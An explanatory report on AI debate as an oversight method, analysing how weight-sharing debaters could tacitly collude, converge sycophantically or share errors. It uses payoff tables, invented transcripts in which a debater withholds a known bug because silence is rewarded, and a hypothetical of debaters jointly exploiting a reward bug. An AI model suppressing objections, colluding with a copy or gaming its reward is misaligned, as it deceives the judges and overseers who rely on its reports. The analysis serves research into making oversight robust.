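# Tacit collusion and premature consensus between AI debaters that share weights

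## How AI debate works as oversight, and what sharing weights means

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train such systems. The two debaters are usually the same model prompted to argue against itself, as the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* mentions. In a separate line of work, also called debate, copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree.

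The need for a second system comes from the way developers train AI models. Human raters, or AI models standing in for them, score a model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. This works only while the rater can tell good output from bad. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for the rater to notice, and training then rewards whatever looks right. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments with human players at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and setting their pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers.

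Researchers call the problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that a solution has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Debate tries to meet this requirement by adding a second, equally capable system to find flaws in the first system's reasoning. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw that the second system points out.

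Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. The program AlphaZero plays Go far better than any human, so a novice cannot tell whether one of its moves is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, the first copy can reply, and so on until the end of the game, when even the novice can count the score.

### The rules of the game

The simplest form of the debate game has five steps.

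1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

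The judge follows a plain-language instruction, for example that the winner is the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The judge therefore chooses a debater directly and an answer only indirectly. One debater can win even when both gave the same answer in step 2, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers first and says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska one statement later.

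If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, Bob should win, since by switching she concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Neither debater lists all the considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply through a very large tree of possible arguments. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, this lets a judge who can make only quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that complexity theorists believe extends far beyond what such a judge could check directly. The single line can stand in for the whole tree because each debater chose the strongest continuation it had. The judge therefore relies both on the objections the debaters raised and on the assumption that those they left out were no stronger.

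Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. The intuition is that a liar has to keep an invented story consistent with everything the opponent could bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. They illustrate this with a small game for human players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, has to say that the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot, so Bob has to invent something else. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

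Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim holds, training will settle at a point where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could gain by doing anything else. The debates are mainly for training, and once it is over, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer. Beth Barnes, who ran the OpenAI experiments, made the same point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She said that a single debate between untrained models gives no particular reason to trust its outcome, and that the hope lies in how the model will change over many rounds of reward for winning.

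Later work changed the rules in ways that affect agreement between the debaters. Many experiments assign the sides, so one debater must argue for a false answer. Others give the two debaters different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic may then agree or disagree with it, so the judge has to interpret any agreement.

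### One model in both seats

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. To produce text, a computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word fragment, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two debaters share weights when they run on the same numbers. They differ in the prompts that assign their roles, in their random draws, and in the text each has written or read so far.

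*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice, who solves competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, the critic. Alice reasons in a private section and then writes a visible solution. Bob receives the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but neither side's private reasoning, and votes eight times on whether Alice wins. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remainder, so if Alice wins six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to one, the game is constant-sum,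 which creates the same opposition between the players as a zero-sum game.

Alice and Bob share the same weights and differ only in a paragraph of instructions. Kenton and colleagues tried two versions of Bob's paragraph without changing the weights. They instructed Bob either to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that matter, or to present the strongest available evidence against Alice's solution.

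The model playing Alice and the model playing Bob still had the same weights after training. In each training step, roughly half of the examples came from each role, and all of them updated the same set of weights. This is called self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself or a recent copy. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go and chess programs when Irving and colleagues proposed it for debate.

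The privacy of each debater's reasoning is a design choice. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, Bob has the same weights as Alice but can't see the drafts, doubts or abandoned attempts behind her solution. If Alice noticed a weak step and concealed it, Bob has to find it without seeing her reasoning.

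Copies were originally used to make the debaters equally strong. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute, and the central claim then does not protect the judge. Running both debaters on the same weights matches their capabilities without anyone having to measure them. Barnes told AXRP that "we probably want two copies of the same model", and described an even match as close to the best that oversight can hope for. Barnes reasoned that if human judges do not favour the truth even slightly when the two sides are equal, other methods are unlikely to help.

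Sharing weights does not make a debate entirely fair, because one debater still speaks first. Irving and colleagues list several remedies, including simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, and a handicap like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go. The roles can also be unequal. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew longer until Bob won on almost every problem, even though Alice and Bob were the same model.

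Copies can also fail to oppose each other at all, which defeats the purpose of a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. They assigned one copy the true statement and the other the false one, and required every argument to fit a general stance on the topic that matched the assigned statement. They thought that without this rule, models tuned to be truthful might exploit ambiguous language and drift towards a shared position, each expressing the same content in different words. They considered this likely enough to guard against, but the rule doesn't establish how often it would have happened.

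### When agreement is the goal

In the other kind of debate, this drift is the desired result. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of its best-known forms, using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Several copies of the model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers in a prompt asking it to use them as advice and give an updated answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds. Most experiments used three copies and two rounds.

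One of their examples is a school problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595 gems. Another misreads the problem, guesses at numbers and arrives at 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixes the rubies but miscounts the emeralds, and answers 560. In the next round it answers 595. The format has worked as intended, but in its last message the corrected copy states only that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees with the one that found 595. It shows no new calculation, so a reader cannot tell whether it redid the sum or just accepted the other copy's answer.

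Identical copies of a model can disagree, and so have something to discuss, because each samples its answer randomly. Du and colleagues observed that copies tended to give different answers where the model was uncertain. They expected discussion to bring the copies to one answer, and used majority voting among copies that answered separately only as a baseline. Later versions usually include a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the typical protocol as independent answers, several rounds of revision, and then a rule such as majority voting to pick the final answer.

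The literature calls both formats debate. This report uses "judged debate" for the contest before a judge and "agreement-seeking discussion" for the exchange that ends in consensus or a vote.

| | Judged debate | Agreement-seeking discussion |
|---|---|---|
| What each participant tries to do | Convince the judge and expose flaws in the other side's case | Improve its own answer with the help of the others' |
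| Who earns a reward, and for what | Each debater, for winning; one gains only what the other loses | Usually nobody; the prompt asks for an updated answer |
| Who decides | A judge who stands outside the exchange | The participants, by consensus or vote |

The middle row needs a qualification. Du and colleagues did no training, so their copies had no reward to pursue, though some later methods do train models by rewarding agreement. Many experiments with judged debate also involve no training. Carro and colleagues, for instance, only prompted their debaters. In such cases, only the instructions set the two sides against each other.

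The bottom row is the most relevant to oversight. In an agreement-seeking discussion, the user gets the answer that the copies settled on. In judged debate, the judge has to draw a conclusion from the exchange, including what the debaters left unsaid. Barnes and colleagues wrote this into their rules, under which each debater lists objections to the other's argument and the other concedes or challenges each one. If no challenged objection remains and the debate could still have gone deeper, the experimenters tell the judge to assume that there is no other obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted. Likewise, in the photograph game, a debater who hears a claim about a pixel and does not use the one reveal on it has admitted that the claim is true.

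Barnes said on AXRP that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opposing debater plays reasonably and raises all the relevant criticisms. Silence from a capable opponent that wants to win is informative, because that opponent would have objected if it had grounds to. A copy of the debater searches for flaws with the same weights that produced the answer, and it may have learned when to object from the same training, so the judge may learn less from its agreement.

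## Tacit collusion, premature consensus and shared error defined

When a debater agrees with a wrong answer, the judge can't tell why, because the agreement reads much the same whatever the reason. The debater may have missed the error, it may have seen the error and deferred to its opponent, or training may have taught it that objecting isn't rewarded. Economists have long studied a version of the last case, in which firms that should compete avoid doing so.

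### Tacit collusion among firms

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) use "tacit collusion" for conduct that earns firms more than normal competition would and doesn't require them to communicate. The firms must compete repeatedly, so that each can expect the others to respond if it cuts its price.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at the same cost. If they compete only once, each undercuts the other until the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. Now suppose they compete every month and both charge a higher price, splitting a profit of 100 a month equally. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole market and earns almost 100 that month. The rival then cuts its price to cost permanently, and neither firm makes a profit again.

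The choice between 100 now and 50 every month depends on how much the firm values future money. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a profit of 1 next month. Keeping the price high is worth 50(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 50/(1 − δ), which is at least 100 when δ is 1/2 or more. With n firms the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, so three firms need a δ of at least 2/3. The threshold rises because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the others' customers.

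Retaliation must cost the firm that broke ranks more than it gained. The other firms must also have an interest in retaliating when the time comes, or nobody would believe the threat. Even where both conditions hold, Ivaldi and colleagues caution that theory is little help in predicting whether a given industry will settle on high prices.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a government that imposes a minimum price above the competitive level, which makes prices high without any firm colluding. He defines collusion by its mechanism, a scheme in which firms reward rivals for keeping to the high price and punish them for departing from it.

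"Tacit" refers to how the firms reach their understanding. Harrington (2021), in *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*, describes a German auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum, in which each new bid had to be at least 10% above the current one. Mannesmann opened with 20 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 18.18 million on blocks 6 to 10. Since 18.18 million plus 10% is about 20 million, T-Mobile could read the lower bid as a proposal that each company take five blocks at 20 million. T-Mobile bid 20 million on blocks 6 to 10, and nobody bid again.

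### What a debate must supply for the term to apply

In a debate, raising an objection is like cutting a price. It helps the debater that raises it, hurts the other debater, and benefits the judge, who is in the customer's position. To collude in the economic sense, the debaters would need to gain jointly from silence, deal with each other repeatedly, and have a way to punish an objection.

Joint gain is the hardest of these to find in a well-designed debate. Two firms can both earn more by charging a high price because their customers pay the extra. In the constant-sum game that Kenton and colleagues used, Bob loses whatever Alice gains from his silence. Both could gain only under a different rule, such as one that rewarded both debaters whenever the judge saw no dispute.

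AI debaters interact repeatedly, but repetition works differently for them than for firms. A debate may have several turns, and a training run has many debates, but a language model doesn't remember earlier debates unless someone puts them in its prompt. Otherwise, earlier debates affect a debater only by changing its weights, which can make it more or less likely to object but gives it no record of whether its opponent attacked it last time.

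Alice needs a later turn to punish Bob for an objection. In a debate with several turns, she could attack a weak point of his that she would otherwise have let pass. In Kenton and colleagues' format she can't, because the debate ends with Bob's critique. The last speaker in a longer debate can also object without facing a reply. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, add that stable collusion requires the parties to detect cheating. Debaters can do this easily, since each reads the other's objections as soon as they appear.

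By this standard, many debates could not contain collusion. Research on AI uses the word more loosely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies it to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including systems that need no threats because their interests already coincide. It also notes that intent may be hard to ascribe to basic systems such as trading algorithms. Harrington imagines a case of this kind, in which two competing shops each hand their pricing to a learning program, neither manager knows the other has done so, and prices rise although nobody planned it. Simulated pricing programs have behaved this way in simple markets.

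Tacit collusion between debaters means that they systematically hold back objections they could make, without stating any agreement, because doing so benefits them jointly or because training reinforced it. The definition has to cover silence that training produced without any plan, and it drops the requirement of a punishment scheme. Silence alone does not prove collusion, just as high prices alone do not prove it among firms, so other evidence has to link the silence to the reward.

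### Agreement that comes too early

Premature consensus occurs when a discussion ends in agreement before the participants have used the information or objections available to them. It can happen without bad motives or faulty reasoning.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people start from the same assumptions, and each knows the other's estimate of a probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that if two such people take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on what the other announces, they reach the same number after finitely many steps. But that number is not always the one they would have reached by telling each other everything they knew.

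*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) illustrates this with two coins. Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the results differ. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she announces 50%. She would have announced 50% after tails too, so Bob learns nothing about her coin and also announces 50%. They agree immediately and will never have a reason to change their estimates, however often they repeat them, even though Bob would have known the answer if Alice had told him she saw heads.

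Information theory can measure what they lost. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. If W is the answer and A and B are the two coins, then I(A; W) = 0 and I(B; W) = 0, because either coin alone gives no information about whether the two differ. But the two coins together determine the answer, so I(A, B; W) = 1 bit. Pieces of information like these, which are independent of each other and may be worth more together than separately, are called complements.

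The opposite case is substitutes, where the pieces of information are independent once the answer is fixed. Suppose Alice and Bob each test whether an answer is correct. Each test is right 80% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the answer had a 50% chance of being correct beforehand. Alice's test is positive, so she announces 80%. Bob can infer her result from that number. If his test is also positive, he announces 94%, and Alice follows him. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that substitutes rule out false consensus. The combined pieces are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, so if each of n participants has at most ε left to add when they agree, the group has left at most nε unused.

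Agreement rarely hides unused information, according to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, and a small change to the coins shows why. Let Bob's coin land heads 51% of the time. Alice now announces 49% if she sees heads and 51% if she sees tails, so Bob can work out her coin and the answer. The false consensus depended on her announcing exactly the same number in both cases. But Bob can tell the cases apart only if Alice states her estimate precisely. If she rounds to the nearest 10%, he hears 50% either way and learns nothing about her coin. AI debaters usually exchange an answer and a few reasons, and many different private findings can lead a debater to say "this looks correct", so the rarity result offers them little protection.

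An observer may also mistake temporary agreement for final agreement. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct an exchange in which two parties each announce 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. The listener learns something from each repetition of 1/4, because in certain situations the speaker would have announced 0 or 1 instead. A judge who ended the discussion when the announcements first matched would have accepted 1/4 instead of 3/4.

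The people in these models never give up a belief without a reason, but language models sometimes do. In sycophantic convergence, a language model abandons its own answer for a peer's merely because the peer holds it. This is also premature consensus, because an available objection goes unused. Unlike in the coin example, one participant had the whole objection and dropped it.

### What one copy can know that the other doesn't

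The coin example needs private information, and two copies of a model may seem to have none. Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of judged debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, in which both debaters see the whole state of the world. They mention only as an extension that each debater might see a different part of it, and they consider this most relevant to questions about human preferences, such as where someone should eat.

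Copies that share weights have learned the same things and usually receive the same question. But one copy's prompt may contain a document that the other's lacks. If the copies reason in private, random sampling can also lead them to different discoveries. For example, one may test an unusual case that the other misses.

A perfectly rational reasoner would gain nothing from such discoveries, because it would already have worked out everything that follows from its evidence. A language model works out only a small part of this in a page of private reasoning, so what it happens to find works like private information. It helps that another sample from the same weights may well find what Bob found, whereas Alice can never see Bob's coin by flipping her own again.

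At the other extreme, both copies may notice exactly the same things. Their agreement then leaves no information unused, and Bob's agreement gives the judge no information beyond Alice's answer.

A shared error is a mistake that all copies of a model make, so none of them has an objection to raise. It can occur even when each copy reports everything it found and none defers to another. Pooling their findings can't supply a point that no copy has, and further rounds of discussion won't help if the copies keep missing it. How often they do so has to be measured.

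### Three questions for telling the causes apart

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) look for these failures in the transcript itself. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, they point out that consensus can come from sycophancy, imitation or dominance as well as from real deliberation. They record each participant's position in every round on a scale from −2 to 2, then calculate what share of the total narrowing of differences happened in a single round. If the spread of positions falls from 1.2 to 0.2 in one round and reaches zero two rounds later, that round accounts for 83% of the narrowing. They treat a high share as a sign of premature collapse.

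This measure works only if the debaters disagree at the start. The two coin-flippers never disagree, so they have no disagreement to narrow, and the formula gives their discussion a perfect score for balance. Another measure, engagement, would give them zero because neither changed position, but it would also give zero to two debaters who were both right from the start.

An experimenter can learn more by running the debater again from the same position and changing one thing at a time. Three questions separate most of the cases:

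1. Does the debater state the objection when asked alone? It receives the question and the proposed answer, but no argument from the other debater, and responds many times.
2. Does it drop the objection after reading the other debater's message? If the message refutes the objection, dropping it is correct. The experimenter therefore uses a message that asserts the answer without giving a relevant reason.
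3. Does it drop the objection only when silence pays? The message stays the same, and only the reward for objecting or agreeing changes.

Competition lawyers ask a question similar to the third. Harrington explains that courts accept conduct as circumstantial evidence of a common plan if it would have harmed each firm acting separately. One case concerned 18 American makers of corrugated containers, who told each other their latest prices on request. Sharing prices this way harms a firm that is really competing, because its rival learns which price to beat. According to a defendant, prices fell by 40% after some of the firms stopped sharing them.

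| Why the debaters agree | States the objection alone? | Drops it after a bare assertion? | Drops it only when silence pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | There is no valid objection | Nothing to drop | Nothing to drop |
| Shared error | No | Nothing to drop | Nothing to drop |
| Premature consensus: nobody pooled the information | Only a part of it | No, the parts were never an objection | No |
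| Premature consensus: sycophantic convergence | Yes | Yes | No, also when objecting pays |
| Tacit collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third question is useful only if the debater responds to the reward described in its prompt. If training has reinforced silence strongly enough, the debater may stay silent whatever reward the prompt describes. If it also stays silent when asked alone, the case looks like shared error. Testing a copy of the model saved before that training can help. If the older copy states the objection and the newer one doesn't, training removed either the ability to find the objection or the habit of stating it.

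### Four invented transcripts

The following four transcripts and the numbers in them are invented. Alice and Bob, two copies of one model, discuss whether a small program will run every night without crashing. One part of the program collects the day's customer ratings in a list. The other part adds them up and divides by how many there are. On a day without ratings, this second part tries to divide by zero and crashes. All four transcripts end with Alice and Bob agreeing that the program will run every night.

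Transcript A, an invented example, shows a shared error. Alice writes that she followed the program through with three ratings and it worked. Bob writes that he tried five ratings and agrees. Neither privately considered a day without ratings, and when the experimenter asks Bob alone, he doesn't mention one in any of twenty attempts.

In Transcript B, which is invented, Alice writes that the averaging part is correct, Bob writes that the collecting part is correct, and they agree. In private, Alice noticed that the division would fail on an empty list but assumed the list would never be empty. Bob noticed that the list is empty on quiet days but assumed the averaging part could handle that. When asked alone, Bob mentions the empty list and sees no problem with it. When the experimenter shows him Alice's private notes, he finds the crash immediately. As with the two coins, neither finding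 seems to settle anything until someone combines them. The debaters reached a premature consensus without either dropping an objection.

In Transcript C, which is invented, Bob first writes that the program will crash on a day without ratings. Alice replies that she is confident it will run every night, and doesn't mention such days. Bob then writes that on reflection he agrees. When asked alone, he states the problem in 18 of 20 attempts. He states it in 4 of 20 after reading Alice's assurance, and in 5 if the prompt also promises him a reward for a successful objection. Bob gives way to Alice's confidence even when a successful objection would earn him a reward, so this is sycophantic convergence.

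In Transcript D, which is invented, Alice writes that the program will run every night, and Bob writes that he has no objection. When Bob is asked alone, he states the problem in 18 of 20 attempts. After he reads Alice's message under a rule that rewards both debaters when the judge sees no dispute, he states it in only 2. When he reads the same message under a rule that rewards him for a successful objection, he states it in 17. His silence depends on the reward, so this is tacit collusion in the broad sense.

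Bob's silence may still not be collusion in Harrington's sense. He might stay silent because agreement earns him a higher reward in this one debate, whatever Alice does afterwards. To check, the experimenter could keep the reward the same and tell Bob that Alice will have no further turn and that they will not meet again. If he now objects, he was probably staying silent because of how she might respond.

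Only transcript C shows the judge any disagreement, and it would show none if Bob had kept his first answer in his private reasoning.

Suppose a programmer repairs the program so that it prints "no ratings today" when the list is empty. Alice and Bob could produce transcript A again word for word, and they would now be right. Bob would again raise no objection when asked alone, so the three questions would give the same results as before. To tell the true agreement from the shared error, someone has to check the answer without relying on either copy, in this case by running the program on a day without ratings.

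## Why opposed rewards are meant to prevent collusion

In the invented transcript D, Bob kept quiet because the rule paid both debaters when the judge saw no dispute. Judged debate normally rules out such a payment. The two debaters divide a fixed reward, so Bob can gain only what Alice loses. The argument that this prevents collusion has three premises:

1. The debaters' rewards always add up to the same total.
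2. Each debater wants its own reward and nothing else.
3. A debater that shows the judge a real flaw in its opponent's case earns more than if it had kept quiet.

If all three hold, a debater that knows of a flaw and doesn't mention it lowers its own expected reward. Suppose Bob has noticed an error in Alice's answer. He would win 50% of the time if he said nothing and 70% if he pointed it out. With a total reward of 1, staying silent lowers his expected reward by 0.2 and raises Alice's by the same amount. She would like him to stay quiet, but she can't offer him anything that leaves them both better off, because whatever she gives him comes out of her own share.

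The debaters' rewards don't have to add up to zero, as long as their total is constant. Kenton and colleagues note that their constant-sum rule has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own. Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards turns 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.25 and −0.25, but it doesn't change which choice is best for either debater.

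Kovařík and Carey write the debaters' opposed rewards as a formula. Each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bridge is safe, and the judge gives its own number at the end of the debate. If Alice answers a, Bob answers b and the judge ends at j, Alice's reward is |j − b| − |j − a|, and Bob's is the negative of Alice's. For example, if Alice answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.6, Alice earns 0.1 and Bob earns −0.1. An argument that moves the judge to 0.5 swaps the two rewards. So whenever an argument would shift the judge, one debater has an incentive to make it and the other has an incentive to prevent it, unless neither reward changes.

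Copies may well give the same answer, and then neither has a reason to argue. If Alice and Bob both answer 0.8, the formula gives each of them 0 whatever the judge decides. The incentive to be truthful then has to come earlier, when they choose their answers without seeing each other's, because an answer with better arguments behind it would have beaten 0.8. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, Bob has a reason to argue even when the answers match, because the judge picks a debater rather than an answer.

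### Why a truce does not pay in repeated debates

Firms that compete every month can keep prices high by threatening a price war. Debaters could try something similar if they carried information from one debate into the next. Irving and colleagues conclude that this possibility doesn't change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a player does at least as well by treating each game as separate.

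Suppose Alice and Bob have each noticed a flaw in the other's case, and exposing it raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If both keep quiet, each wins half the time. The same is true if both speak, because the gains cancel. If only Bob speaks, he wins 70% of the time.

Alice proposes a truce and threatens to attack Bob in every later debate if he breaks it. Let δ again be the discount factor, here the value today of a reward of 1 in the next debate. Keeping the truce is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) to Bob. Breaking it gives him 0.7 now and 0.5 in every later debate, which is worth 0.2 more than keeping it for any δ. The threat doesn't deter Bob because he expects 0.5 per debate from an open fight, the same as from the truce.

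Alice can't find a harsher threat either. Kovařík and Carey rely on a standard result that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected reward, called the value of the game. Bob can secure that value by playing well, whatever Alice does. In an even debate, the value is 0.5.

### Rules that pay for a quiet debate

Debaters have a reason to collude when the rules let them gain or lose together. Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may adopt the attitude "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Their two examples of rules that could cause this are a reward for both debaters if both answers seem good and a penalty for both if the debate is inconclusive.

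The table extends the example of the two flaws. In its last two rows, each debater also gets a bonus if the judge finds nothing wrong with either answer. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Both keep quiet | Only Bob objects | Both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant total of 1 | 0.5 each | Bob 0.7, Alice 0.3 | 0.5 each |
| Bonus of 0.1 each | 0.6 each | Bob 0.7, Alice 0.3 | 0.5 each |
| Bonus of 0.3 each | 0.8 each | Bob 0.7, Alice 0.3 | 0.5 each |

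With a bonus of 0.1, the debaters are in the same position as two firms deciding whether to cut their prices. In a single debate, Bob still gets a higher reward by objecting. Over many debates, he gets 0.6 each time under the truce and only 0.5 in a fight, so he now loses reward if Alice carries out her threat. Keeping the truce is worth 0.6/(1 − δ) to him, and breaking it is worth 0.7 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ). He does at least as well by keeping it if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for the two firms.

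With a bonus of 0.3, the debaters can collude without threats or a second debate. If Alice keeps quiet, Bob earns 0.8 by doing the same and 0.7 by objecting. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since Bob would earn only 0.3 by keeping quiet while Alice objected, but both debaters prefer the equilibrium in which they keep quiet. Some methods for training models in agreement-seeking discussion deliberately reward agreement.

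A bonus for honesty has the same weakness. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, and they consider rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but conclude that this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance in a way the judge could apply, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. In the vacation example, Alice might say that Bali requires no passport, and Bob might confirm it. A judge who can't check would see two matching accounts and reward both, whereas under the original rule Bob would have won by correcting Alice.

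Penalties can also create a shared interest. If both debaters lose whenever the judge ends up confused, both have a reason to avoid confusing the judge. A designer might want this rule because a losing debater would benefit from confusion if it counted as a draw worth 0.5. Suppose a debater has a 20% chance of winning and can make an obscure argument that confuses the judge half the time and otherwise changes nothing. The argument would raise its expected reward from 0.2 to 0.35 if confusion counts as a draw, but lower it to 0.1 if both debaters lose. Irving and colleagues expect this kind of gambling when debates end in a plain win or loss, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight.

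But the penalty also discourages honest objections. Suppose Bob has noticed a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. If he says nothing, he wins 50% of the time. If he raises it, the judge gets confused 10% of the time, and otherwise Bob wins 55% of the time. His expected reward for raising the flaw depends on what happens when the judge is confused:

- If confusion is a draw worth half, he earns 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, which is more than the 0.5 he earns by keeping quiet.
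- If confusion means that both lose, he earns 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so he does better by keeping quiet.

The result depends on the starting chance of 50% and on the assumption that the 55% applies only when the judge isn't confused. If Bob won 55% of all debates after objecting, including those where the judge was confused, he would object under either rule.

Under the joint penalty, Bob breaks even when the risk of confusion c satisfies (1 − c) × 0.55 = 0.5, so c = 1/11, or about 9.1%. In general, if an objection raises his chance of winning from p to p + d, he should keep quiet once the risk of confusion exceeds d/(p + d). For an objection that raises his chance from 50% to 80%, that threshold is 37.5%, but for one that raises it to 51%, the threshold is only about 2%. The penalty therefore first suppresses subtle objections, the ones a judge is least likely to think of alone.

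A length penalty can do the same. If every turn lowers both debaters' rewards by 0.03, and an objection adds one turn for Bob and one for Alice's reply, the objection lowers each debater's reward by 0.06. An objection that raises Bob's chance of winning by 5 percentage points is then no longer worth making. A fixed word limit, like the ones in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, doesn't penalize an objection that fits within it.

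Irving and colleagues propose a different remedy for gambling, in which the judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1 and gives Bob the negative of that score. Debaters would then have a reason to avoid desperate arguments that lower their expected scores, and the game would stay zero-sum. However, the judge would have to decide how much better one side did, which is harder than naming a winner.

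Keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee that Bob will speak. Suppose a confused judge always rules for Alice. The rewards still add up to 1, but Bob again earns 0.495 by raising the flaw and 0.5 by keeping quiet. Alice would prefer him to speak, since she would then earn 0.505. This isn't collusion, because only Bob benefits from his silence, but the judge still misses the objection.

### Debaters that want something else

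A constant-sum rule determines only the reward a model receives during training, so the trained model may pursue something else that merely accompanied that reward.

Suppose that whenever a debater won in training, the judge named it the winner and a program then added a point to its score. One debater, Alice, might have learned to pursue being named the winner, and the other, Bob, to pursue the point. As long as the same debater always gets both, Alice and Bob are opponents. But if a bug could make the program give Bob the point when the judge named Alice, both could get what they had learned to pursue, and they would have a reason to work together to trigger the bug.

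Different beliefs can also create a common interest between opponents. Suppose Alice and Bob can ask the judge to end the debate and decide it by looking up a figure. Each is 70% sure that the figure supports their own side. Each therefore expects a reward of 0.7 from the lookup and 0.5 from continuing to argue, so both are happy to drop their remaining objections. Their expected rewards add up to 1.4, although their actual rewards will still add up to 1.

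Debaters that share weights mostly avoid both problems because they are likely to pursue the same proxy for winning and make similar predictions, at least until their private reasoning diverges during a debate.

Two copies of a model can safely share a goal only if the goal depends on which side each is debating. Copies that each want their own side to win are opponents. But if both want the judge to be satisfied, or the developer to keep using the model, their interests are the same, and a constant-sum reward can't make them opponents unless training has made them care about that reward.

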